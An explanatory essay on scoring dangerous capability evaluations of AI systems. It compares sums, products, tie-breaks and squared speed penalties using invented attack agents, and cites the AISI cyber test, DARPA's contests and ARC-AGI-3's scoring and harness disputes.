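# Combining speed and success into one score for dangerous capability evaluations

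## What these evaluations measure and how speed enters the score

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a guarded computer network or helping a novice to produce a virus. Government institutes, AI developers, non-profit groups and security companies run these tests, often before a developer releases a new model. Alignment tests, by contrast, check whether a system behaves as its developers and users intend. An obedient model can still be dangerous because it may carry out harmful orders.

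*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a model's skill dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. Being good at a difficult task is not enough. The danger is significant when the skill would let more people cause the harm, or let them cause it faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or with less chance of discovery. Speed is therefore one of several factors in the guide's account of danger.

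To run one such test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for practice attacks. The aim was to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a way in when the designers have not planted one (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, which suits a test of what a model can do rather than what it will agree to do. The results came out in December 2026. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that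 finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

### From runs to a verdict

A run is one attempt by a system at one task. It ends when the system reaches the goal, gives up or hits a limit. Evaluators need several runs because the same system with the same instructions may succeed on one and fail on the next. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, noted in its 2024 example protocol for such evaluations that results varied a good deal between runs, even with the randomness in the model's choice of words set to zero.

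The success rate is the share of runs that reach the goal, and it only estimates how the system would do over a very large number of runs. Even 12 successes in 12 independent runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, because a system with that rate would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time, and 5% is the usual cut-off for calling a result unlikely. Evaluators also need a rule about which runs to count. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record covers only the runs that finished, and counting unfinished runs as failures would give a lower success rate.

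The figure matters because evaluators use it to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Many developers have published safety frameworks with these thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as points where a capability would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, groups many of its tests by the threshold they help to judge. When OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical for cybersecurity in November 2026, it initially limited access to selected customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026).

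METR's protocol applies the verdict to four actions a developer might take: keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), using the model internally, releasing it, or building a stronger one. The protocol also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the margin of error around a model's score includes the threshold, the developer must do more runs until the whole margin lies below it, or treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

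A yes-or-no verdict creates demand for a single number. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, describes a way to produce one. Evaluators run tests at several levels of difficulty, plot the success rate at each level, and find the difficulty at which the curve falls below a rate chosen beforehand, such as 10%. That difficulty is the model's capability level. Irregular acknowledges that this method discards detail, but argues that decision-makers often need one figure. Judging risk from that figure also requires a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps and under what constraints.

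### What "speed" can mean

All of this concerns success alone. Speed is how little of a stated resource a system uses to do a piece of work, and evaluators have at least four resources to choose from:

- environment actions, meaning separate interactions with the outside world, such as a command sent to a computer or a move in a game;
- tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, including the text of its own reasoning;
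- dollars, chiefly the price of those tokens;
- clock time, the hours between the start of a run and its end.

On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra by similar factors in clock time and cost. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a solution by the newer model, against 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one, which makes the newer model about 2.8 times faster and 2.6 times cheaper.

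Two systems can rank differently depending on whether speed is measured in actions, tokens, dollars or clock time. Suppose system A writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before each of 10 actions, and system B writes 1,000 tokens before each of 100 actions. A takes a tenth as many actions as B but writes five times as many tokens, 500,000 against 100,000. If A's tokens cost $2 per million and B's cost $20, then A is cheaper, at $1 against $2. Clock time can differ from all three measures. Ten copies of a system that divide the work may finish in a tenth of the time without saving any tokens, while a scan of a large network may take an hour in which the model writes almost nothing.

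The choice of resource can therefore determine which system counts as fast. The best documented score that combines speed with success is the one used in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no instructions. Because it doesn't test dangerous capabilities, its lessons about scoring apply to tests that do only with care. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) considers counting data, time, computing power or risk, but chooses actions, partly because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines. Reasoning steps and tool calls that leave the game unchanged do not count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing credit. That is defensible in a test of how quickly a player learns a new game. It would be odd in a measure of an attack, because someone has to pay for that reasoning. The foundation does plot the dollar cost of each run on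 a separate axis of its leaderboard.

A count of actions or hours is hard to interpret without a human reference, which is the number of actions or the time that a chosen human needed for the same work. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public try each game, and the reference for a level is the upper-median player among those who completed it, for instance the third best of five. METR instead grades its tasks by how long they take a person, from about a minute to 256 hours. The choice of human matters a great deal because a system that seems slow compared with an expert may seem fast compared with a beginner.

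Speed can also enter the score through the budget limit, which is the amount of tokens, money, actions or time after which evaluators stop a run and count it as a failure. This limit can lower a slow system's success rate even when nobody intended to score speed. METR recommends a token budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour that the task would need.

### Why count speed at all

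Evaluators who want speed in the score argue that it helps measure both skill and threat. With unlimited trial and error, a system may stumble on a solution that it could not have worked out, so its success shows less skill than the same success in a few moves. The ARC Prize Foundation counts actions partly for this reason, so that blind searching earns less than forming an idea of how the game works and acting on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier report, treats efficiency as a fundamental part of measuring intelligence. Speed also matters for threat because few criminals will pay for an attack that costs more than it brings in, and METR describes price as "threat-relevant". A model that fails even with a budget of twice the cost of human labour is a poor fit for any threat that depends on AI costing no more than human labour. But METR also accepts that success at a price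 well above the human one might still be worrying. A government with a valuable target, for example, might pay twenty times the going rate. Counting actions suits the argument about skill, while counting dollars or hours suits the argument about threat.

A combined score is one number computed from both success and speed. It is convenient but can conceal differences that matter. For example, runs with the same official ARC-AGI-3 score can differ in efficiency, so *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that supports models in interactive games, also reports the total number of actions. AISI instead reported successes, hours and dollars separately in its Zero Energy results. AISI said that the results supported a Critical rating for both successful models, although one typically needed almost three times as long as the other.

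### Two ways for a score to mislead

A misleading score can lead evaluators to judge a dangerous system safe, or to judge a safe system dangerous.

If evaluators judge a dangerous system safe, the developer may release it without the protections it needs. Under the sample text in METR's *pre frontier safety framework*, written for developers whose models are behind the leaders, poor results on cheap tests of worrying capabilities are one of the conditions for believing that a model is safe to develop and deploy. Evaluators have long known that a system can score low and still have a narrow but dangerous ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that some systems might have dangerous capabilities in certain areas despite poor scores on general benchmarks, and METR says that its own tasks would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using a computer. Including speed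 in the score can lead to the same mistake, because a system with the full dangerous ability can score low merely for being slow.

Judging a safe system dangerous usually does less harm than judging a dangerous one safe, but it still does some. The developer delays a release or restricts access, and people who would have used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks have to wait. In 2024, METR advised setting the first thresholds very conservatively and, when a model crossed one, often pausing to build better tests before paying for expensive protections. It considered a month a reasonable pause. This approach deliberately favors false alarms over missed dangers, which makes sense while better tests are cheap and quick to build. But developers will stop taking an evaluation seriously if it keeps flagging models that turn out to be harmless. A combined score can add to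 the false alarms by giving a system credit for doing the harmless part of a task very quickly.

### Three invented agents

An invented example lets us compare scoring rules on the same facts. The test, which might be an attack on a company network, has five stages of increasing harm, from mapping the machines to controlling all of them. The human reference is 100 actions per stage. Three agents (AI systems that issue commands and act on the results by themselves) take the test. Each agent performs the same way in every run, so luck doesn't affect the scores.

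| Agent | Stages completed | Actions per completed stage | Total actions on completed stages | Plain completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 100% |
| B | 2 of 5 | 100 | 200 | 40% |
| C | 5 of 5 | 10 | 50 | 100% |

Agent A finishes the attack but takes four times as long as the human. Agent B keeps pace with the human for two stages but never completes the third. Agent C also finishes, using a tenth as many actions as the human.

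Plain completion is the share of stages that an agent completes, regardless of the resources it uses. It gives credit for partial progress, which *VISTA* separates from the success rate. Agent B gets some credit, but if the goal is the whole attack, its success rate is zero, while Agents A and C succeed every time.

Completion alone doesn't show how fast an agent works, which a defender would want to know. Agents A and C both have 100% completion, but Agent C is forty times faster. A security team watching the network has 2,000 chances to notice Agent A and only 50 to notice Agent C, so it is reasonable to want a score that separates them.

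Suppose the harm that worries evaluators comes in the last stages of an attack, which Agent A can complete and Agent B cannot. If a combined score ranks Agent B higher because Agent A was slow, a threshold between their scores will wrongly clear Agent A and wrongly flag Agent B. No threshold can flag Agent A without also flagging Agent B.

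## Adding or multiplying speed and success

Evaluators can merge completion and speed into one number by adding or multiplying them. With the three invented agents, both methods rank Agent B above Agent A, although Agent A finishes the attack and Agent B does not. In the table below, speed is the human reference of 100 actions divided by the agent's actions per completed stage, capped at 1. The weighted sum gives completion and speed a weight of 0.5 each.

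| Agent | Completion | Speed | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agent A scores 0.6 higher than Agent B on completion but 0.75 lower on speed, so its combined score is lower when the two are weighted equally. Its combined score is higher than Agent B's once completion has more than five ninths (about 56%) of the weight.

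A sum can also give credit to an agent that achieves nothing. Suppose evaluators compute speed from all of an agent's actions, and an agent gives up after one. It gets 0 for completion and 1 for speed, so its equal-weight sum is 0.5. An agent that carries out the whole attack at a hundredth of the human speed gets only slightly more, 0.505. A product gives the agent that quits 0, whatever its speed. But it gives the slow agent only 0.01, a fortieth of Agent B's score, even though the slow agent completed the attack. ARC-AGI-3 uses a product that squares the speed ratio, which lowers slow agents' scores even further.

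In a sum, a heavy weight on completion can correct the ranking. If that weight is above 62.5%, an agent that finishes all five stages beats Agent B no matter how slow it is. For the same agent to always beat one that quickly finishes four stages, the weight must be above 83%. In a product, where the weights are exponents, no weight below 100% gives the same guarantee, but with a heavy weight on completion, an agent that finishes all five stages would score below Agent B only if it were extremely slow.

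An idle system can still earn credit when subscores are multiplied. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems attacked and defended software. The organisers multiplied three subscores, for availability, security and evaluation. According to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), one competitor simulated an entry that took no action and concluded that it would have finished third. Multiplying gives zero only when a subscore is zero, and the idle entry evidently kept all three above zero often enough to rank that high.

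### When one part can make up for another

People who build indexes of national performance face the same choice. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls a method compensatory if a large enough advantage on one criterion can offset a disadvantage on another. It compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with a country that scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6. If the analyst instead multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root, the uneven country gets 2.14 and the even one still gets 6. The handbook calls this an "in-between solution" because a strength can still make up for a weakness but has to be much larger to do so.

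In sums and products, a weight is a rate of exchange, as the OECD handbook explains, though many people read it as a measure of importance. Giving completion half the weight means that evaluators would accept losing one stage in five in return for a gain of 0.2 in speed. Few would agree to that if the lost stage were the one that gives control of every machine.

Adding also assumes that each part contributes separately. The handbook's counterexample is air pollution, where several acidic gases do much more harm to plants together than the sum of what each does alone. Speed and success also interact, because speed helps an attacker little if the attack fails.

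The OECD handbook advises against both sums and products when no gain in one part should make up for a loss in another. The simplest alternative is to compare success first and use speed only to break ties, which ranks the invented agents C, A, B. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out practice attacks, similarly compares efficiency only where two set-ups had the same outcome. The tie-break assumes that faster is better, but the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) warns that a very short run may indicate shallow exploration. Evaluators can also report the measures separately. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), another survey, lists success rate, time to success and cost per success this way.

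If agents are ranked by success first, one with a 91% success rate would beat one with 90% even if it were a hundred times slower. With a dozen runs each, that difference in success is probably luck, so evaluators would have to treat success rates as tied when the difference could be chance. The OECD handbook also warns that an indicator with more than half the weight in a non-compensatory ranking becomes a "dictator". This objection is serious when several goals are equally legitimate, as in an index of national welfare, but weaker in a danger test, where the harm usually depends on the attack succeeding.

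### The Closed-Loop Capability score

Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*, both add and multiply. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security.) Their Closed-Loop Capability score is for agents that find a flaw, confirm that an attacker could exploit it, repair it and check the repair:

score = efficacy × agentic efficiency

Efficacy is a weighted sum of three parts:

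- completion, the share of targets for which the agent produces a patch that applies, builds and passes the tests;
- correctness, the share of those patches that really fix the flaw;
- time efficiency, which is 1 minus the average share of the time budget that the agent uses, and never less than 0.

Agentic efficiency concerns how much capability the agent brings to the task. Evaluators grade six capabilities, among them planning, memory and tool use, on a scale from 1 to 5. At planning level 1 an agent follows fixed prompts, and at level 5 it improves its own methods from one task to the next. For each capability, the evaluators compare the level that the agent deployed with the level that the task required. If the agent is at or above the required level, it gets

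sub-score = exp(−β × (deployed level − required level))

where β is a severity factor. If it is below the required level, its sub-score is the deployed level divided by the required one. Agentic efficiency is the weighted average of the six sub-scores.

For planning, Khurana and Jain suggest a severity factor of about ln 2, or 0.69, so that an extra level that doubles the cost halves the sub-score. If a task requires planning at level 2 and an agent uses level 5, its planning sub-score is exp(−3 × ln 2), or 1/8. If all six capabilities have equal weight and the agent matches the requirement on the other five, its agentic efficiency is about 0.85. If it overshoots by three levels on all six, with the same severity factor, its agentic efficiency is 1/8, and it would score 0.125 instead of 1 even if it repaired every flaw correctly and almost instantly.

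An agent that plans too little loses less than one that plans too much. At level 1 on the same task, its planning sub-score is 1/2, four times that of the agent at level 5. Khurana and Jain intend this difference to discourage excess complexity more severely. But a score used to judge danger should not fall as an agent shows more capability. An agent that displays level-5 planning on an easy target is more concerning because it could use that planning on a harder one.

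Clock time counts only toward efficacy, so "agentic efficiency" does not measure speed. An agent can still lose credit twice if its extra planning also takes longer. Because efficacy includes time, the formula can give some credit for "an efficient failure", although Khurana and Jain write that multiplying the two factors prevents this. An agent that gives up on every target after a tenth of the time budget earns nothing for completion or correctness and 0.9 for time, so with equal weights its efficacy is 0.3.

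Khurana and Jain designed the score to compare agents that organisations might deploy to find and repair flaws. A company choosing between two agents that fix the same flaws has good reason to prefer the simpler one. Khurana and Jain also ask evaluators to show that the ranking holds over a small range of weights and severity factors. This check would expose a fragile ranking like that of Agents A and B, which flips at 56%. It would not correct the direction of the score, because every positive severity factor penalises excess capability.

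### The CTF Competency Index

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) apply a plain weighted sum to attack skills in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*. They tested seven models on 50 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are hacking exercises solved by recovering a hidden piece of text called the flag. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared a summary of each run with a human expert's solution and rated six factors: understanding of the vulnerability, thoroughness of reconnaissance, exploitation method, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The CTF Competency Index is the average of the six ratings.

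Recovering the flag is not one of the factors. Efficiency and exploitation method each carry a sixth of the weight, so an agent with five perfect ratings and one zero scores 0.83 whether the zero is for wasting effort or for having no workable attack. The efficiency rating is a language model's judgment, not a count of actions, tokens, dollars or hours.

These choices affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher index than Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Flash solved 32 of the 50 challenges at an average cost of $0.26 and Pro solved 24 at an average of $0.33. Shao and colleagues attribute Flash's lower index to a less systematic approach, and argue that evaluators should look at the quality of reasoning as well as the number of solutions. Looking at the quality of reasoning may help developers improve an agent, but for judging danger, the model that solves more challenges for less money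 is more worrying.

Partial credit can reveal a danger that a pass/fail score misses. In one challenge, DeepSeek V3 had to turn a file of numbers into a QR code and read the flag from it. It produced the QR code, but the test environment lacked working software to scan it, and two attempts to decode it failed. The run counts as a failure, yet the agent received 0.75 on all six factors. An evaluator should probably trust the 0.75, since an attacker could have scanned the QR code with an ordinary phone.

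### The time multiplier in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's more recent contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), multiplied points by a time factor but limited how much a slow system could lose. DARPA (2025) describes a contest in which systems have limited time to find and patch flaws in software, so this was a test of defence and not of danger. In its official scoring guide, AIxCC (2025) defines the time multiplier as

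τ = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time window)

The multiplier τ is 1 at the start of the window, 0.75 halfway through and 0.5 at the deadline. A system earns 2τ points for proving that a flaw exists, 6τ for a working patch and 1τ for correctly judging whether a security alert is genuine. A patch that fails earns nothing. A working patch submitted at the deadline earns 3 points, more than the 2 for the fastest possible proof.

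A floor of this kind would change the ranking of the invented agents. If each stage is worth one point and Agent A loses half of each point for slowness, it gets 2.5 points and Agent B gets 2. With a floor of one half, an agent that finishes every stage always beats one that finishes less than half of them. Agent A would still lose to an agent that quickly finished three stages for 3 points. The floor would have to be above 0.8 to guarantee that an agent that finishes all five stages beats one that finishes four.

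A bonus for speed makes sense in a defensive contest because a flaw remains open to attackers until someone patches it. The bonus also influenced how the teams built their systems. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), another survey with the same short title, found that all seven finalists submitted proofs as soon as possible, since a correct duplicate did not lower their accuracy. Teams were more cautious with patches for flaws they had not proved. The security company Theori made its system wait at least 45 minutes before submitting such patches, and the team Lacrosse held them until 30 minutes before the deadline. Both gave up time points to avoid wrong submissions.

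They had reason to be careful, because the total for each challenge was subject to a second multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. A system that was right half the time lost only 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Theori lost 16.3 points in all to these penalties and fell from second place to third, 8.7 points behind the company Trail of Bits.

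However, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gap between the teams came from how reliably their systems ran during the 143-hour final. They could not tell whether a low score reflected a lack of ability, an outage or a choice of strategy. The team 42-b3yond-6ug scored only 14.2 points for patches, mainly because of a bug in the code that submitted them.

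## Penalties for slowness

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a slow system could lose at most half of its points. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games, is much harsher. For each level that an AI completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A slowness penalty is any rule that lowers the credit for a success as a system uses more of a resource. For example, one rule compares the number of actions an AI takes to complete a level with a human reference. Matching the human earns 100% for the level, taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. An AI that beats the human can earn up to 115%, and one that never completes the level earns 0%.

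*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the benchmark, cites "success weighted by path length" as the model for the penalty. Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed this measure in 2018 for robots that have to find their way to a target. A robot scores 0 if it never arrives. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path it took, so a robot that travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5.

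The ARC Prize Foundation thought half credit was too generous for an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person, because that score would be too close to the scores of systems that play nearly as well as people. It also wanted to discourage brute force. The two best entries in its 2025 preview contest both searched through as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination. Squaring the ratio of human actions to AI actions lowers such an agent's score far more than using the plain ratio does.

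Squaring spreads out the scores near the human level. The gap between an AI at the human count and one at twice that count grows from 50 points to 75. But among slow systems, squaring shrinks the gap between five times and ten times the human count from 10 points to 3. A squared score is therefore poorly suited to comparing systems that are all much slower than people.

### How the exponent changes the ranking

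Squaring the ratio cannot change which system ranks first on a single completed level, since the faster system has the higher ratio and so the higher square. The exponent can affect the ranking when evaluators average over several levels, because one system may slowly complete a level that another never completes. A larger exponent brings the score for a slow success closer to the score for a failure.

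Squaring the speed ratio reverses the ranking of the two invented agents. Agent A finishes all five stages but takes four times as many actions as the human, and Agent B finishes only the first two, at human speed. ARC-AGI-3 gives later levels more weight, so the five stages would count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. Agent A earns (100/400)², or 6.25%, on every stage and therefore 6.25% overall. Agent B earns full credit on the first two stages, which are worth 3/15, or 20%, of the total. Without squaring, Agent A would get 25% and Agent B would still get 20%.

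With an exponent of p, Agent A scores (1/4)^p. Agent B scores 1/5 for any p, because its ratio is 1. The two agents tie when 4^p = 5, which gives p = ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.16.

| Exponent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 (plain ratio) | 25% | 20% |
| 1.16 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 (ARC-AGI-3) | 6.25% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 20% |

Neither agent's behavior changes from row to row. An evaluator who chose an exponent of 2 instead of 1 just to spread out the scores would reverse the agents' ranking without having considered which agent is more dangerous.

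Agent A is not an extreme case either. When the ratio is squared, an agent that finishes every stage scores lower than Agent B if it needs more than 2.24 times the human count. Above 1.22 times, it scores lower than an agent that completes four stages at human speed but never the last one. With the unsquared ratio, these thresholds are 5 and 1.5.

The same reversal has happened in real runs. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In the nine-level game bp35, one run solved six levels and scored 46.67%, while another solved eight and scored 31.75%. The first score is the most that the first six levels can earn, so that run lost nothing for slowness. The second run could have earned up to 80% but lost more than half of that. If it was equally slow on every level, it used about 1.6 times the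 reference number of actions, and a plain ratio would have given it about 50%, more than the first run.

### Whose count is the reference?

The formula squares the human count as well as the AI's, so setting the human reference 20% too high raises a slow agent's credit by 44%, and setting it 20% too low cuts the credit by 36%. In the invented test, a human reference of 180 actions per stage instead of 100 would raise Agent A's score to 20.25%. Agent B cannot score above 20% because it never completes the other three stages, so choosing a slower human would be enough to put Agent A first.

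When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, it compared each AI with the second-best of about ten people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize changed this baseline in April because scores depended too much on luck, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution. When the baseline came from an unusually efficient player, one such guess could largely determine the score.

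The reference is now the upper median for each level, which is the slower of the two middle results when an even number of people complete the level. The same update also raised the ceiling, and together the two changes raised the scores of people and machines by about half a percentage point. That increase is large relative to the scores of frontier models at launch, which were all below half a point.

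A median is more stable than a second-best result, but it still depends on how many people completed the level. In bp35, only two of 14 testers completed all nine levels, so the reference for the last level is based on two people. The median also leaves out everyone who gave up. An evaluator who wants to compare an AI with a typical person, including that person's failures, needs a different figure.

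### The dispute over the launch scores

The foundation announced that people could solve 100% of the games while every frontier model scored below 1%. These figures were not on the same scale, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The 100% meant that at least two people had solved each game, while the models' scores were squared comparisons with the second-best player.

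In *ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion thread, a user relayed a longer list of objections from the X account scaling01. The critics said that readers could not tell from the score how many levels a model had completed, and that the second-best player was not an average person. They also roughly estimated that if a median tester solves 60% of the puzzles and needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player, that tester scores 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or about 27%.

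The foundation's own data support the critics on this point. Of the 342 recordings it released of people playing the 25 public games, 145 (42%) end with the whole game solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in making its own model's score look less poor, and its figure is higher than the critics' 27% partly because the easier reference was in force by then. But on either estimate, an AI that played like an average tester would have scored well under 100%.

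Members of the benchmark's team replied in the thread that the testers were ordinary people, many of them out of work, and that even the best fell well short of ideal play. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the reference was superhuman, but it doesn't address the complaint that readers would mistake the score for a success rate. Some did. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model "solves fewer than 1 in 10 games" and that humans reliably score above 90%. The 7.8% is not the share of games solved, and nothing in the human data supports the 90% figure.

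### What the early models had completed

The launch leaderboard covered the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps unpublished and uses to test models through their developers' interfaces. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.00%. The leaderboard did not include the number of completed levels.

The rules limit how much the penalty could have lowered a score. To save money, the foundation stopped a run once it had used five times the human count on a level, so a completed level earned at least (1/5)², or 4%, of its full credit. Removing the penalty could therefore multiply a score by at most 25, which would take Gemini from 0.37% to 9.25%. The low scores came mainly from levels that the models never completed.

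Within that bound, very different completion rates can produce the same score. Suppose that each semi-private game has six levels, the minimum in the designers' specification. Gemini's 0.37% could then come from three levels of a single game, completed at close to human speed, or from about 80 of the 330 levels, completed at nearly five times the human count. Telling these cases apart would require looking at the runs themselves.

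ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. In the public game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed only the first of seven levels, in 37 actions, and scored 2.04%. That level carries 1/28 of the weight, so even at human speed the model would have scored 3.57%. In ar25 it completed only the first of eight levels and scored 0.15%, which implies that it took about 4.3 times as many actions as the human baseline. Without the penalty it would have scored 2.78%, which is eighteen times as much but still very low.

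The recordings also support the foundation's decision not to reward completion alone. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of ka59 on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported the active character. The error happened not to matter there, but it made the model fail the second level. Completing a level was therefore weak evidence that the model understood the game. The number of actions would not have revealed the error either, since the model took 37 on the first level, close to the human count of about 28.

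### What the harness held back

Apart from the penalty, the scores also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 was deliberately plain, giving models a short prompt, no tools and no advice about the games.

OpenAI found two features of this harness that put its models at a disadvantage. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", in which the model summarises older material. After these changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,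 and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had passed the first level under the official harness.

A harness that lets the model write and run code raises scores much further. In *Schema* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all 183 levels of the public games and scored 96.7%. The same model on the same games scored 13.3%, 38.3% or 96.7%, depending on the software around it. GPT-5.4's launch score of 0.26% also greatly understated what it could do. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) put it in a coding agent that builds a working model of each game as a program. The agent fully solved eight of the 25 public games, with a mean score of 41.29%.

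The public games are easier, which explains some of the jump from 0.26% to 41%. It can't explain most of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, a difference of less than a factor of two. Preparation is a more serious concern, because people who build harnesses can study the public games first. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that one perfect public score came from final replays after development on those same games.

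The format of the games may also have held models back. The harness presents each game as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.37% at launch, cleared every level of all five. Some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, so the text versions are not exact copies and may simply be easier.

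The foundation had argued from its own trials that the format was not the obstacle. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University researchers, and 0% without it. On another game it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that a model can handle the grid if people supply the right strategy, but that hand-built strategies do not carry over to new games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, added on X that ordinary people solve the games without special help, so an AI with general intelligence should not need any.

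That argument is persuasive against strategies written for particular games, but much weaker against settings that any customer can switch on. Chollet accepted this distinction when OpenAI published its results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark and approved general settings, provided that developers state them along with the cost. The article's headline comparison does not hold, because it sets OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games with the standard harness, slightly higher than OpenAI's result.

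By September the foundation was testing models with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. Each is the best score across several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks. Changing only the effort setting moved the score between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, but every setting scored above 96% with the other.

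Small details of a harness can also affect scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) added one instruction that encouraged an agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, after which a script told it to continue. This raised the mean ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points but used more tokens. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, an effect of that size would have been several times larger than any frontier model's score.

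### Progress with the harness held fixed

Better harnesses do not account for the whole rise. Scores on the semi-private games climbed steeply even with the standard harness:

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Score with standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.71% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.17% |

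The last figure comes from an earlier version of Fable 5.2 than the one Anthropic released. Models using the harness that suits them best have now reached the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November.

Much of the rise in the table must be real progress, since neither the penalty nor the basic interface changed enough to explain an increase from 0.37% to 81%. It is less certain how general the progress is, because developers can train models on many similar games. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks. It made the private games different from the public ones to limit the effect of such training.

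A squared score can exaggerate the pace of improvement, though. Suppose a model that already completes every level goes from using five times as many actions as humans to using the same number. Its score rises by a factor of 25, from 4% to 100%, while its completion rate does not change. Someone who followed only the score would mistake a steady gain in efficiency for a sudden new ability. The foundation did not publish completion and speed separately for each model, so the published scores do not show how much of the rise from March to November came from models using fewer actions.

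### Do action counts measure experience?

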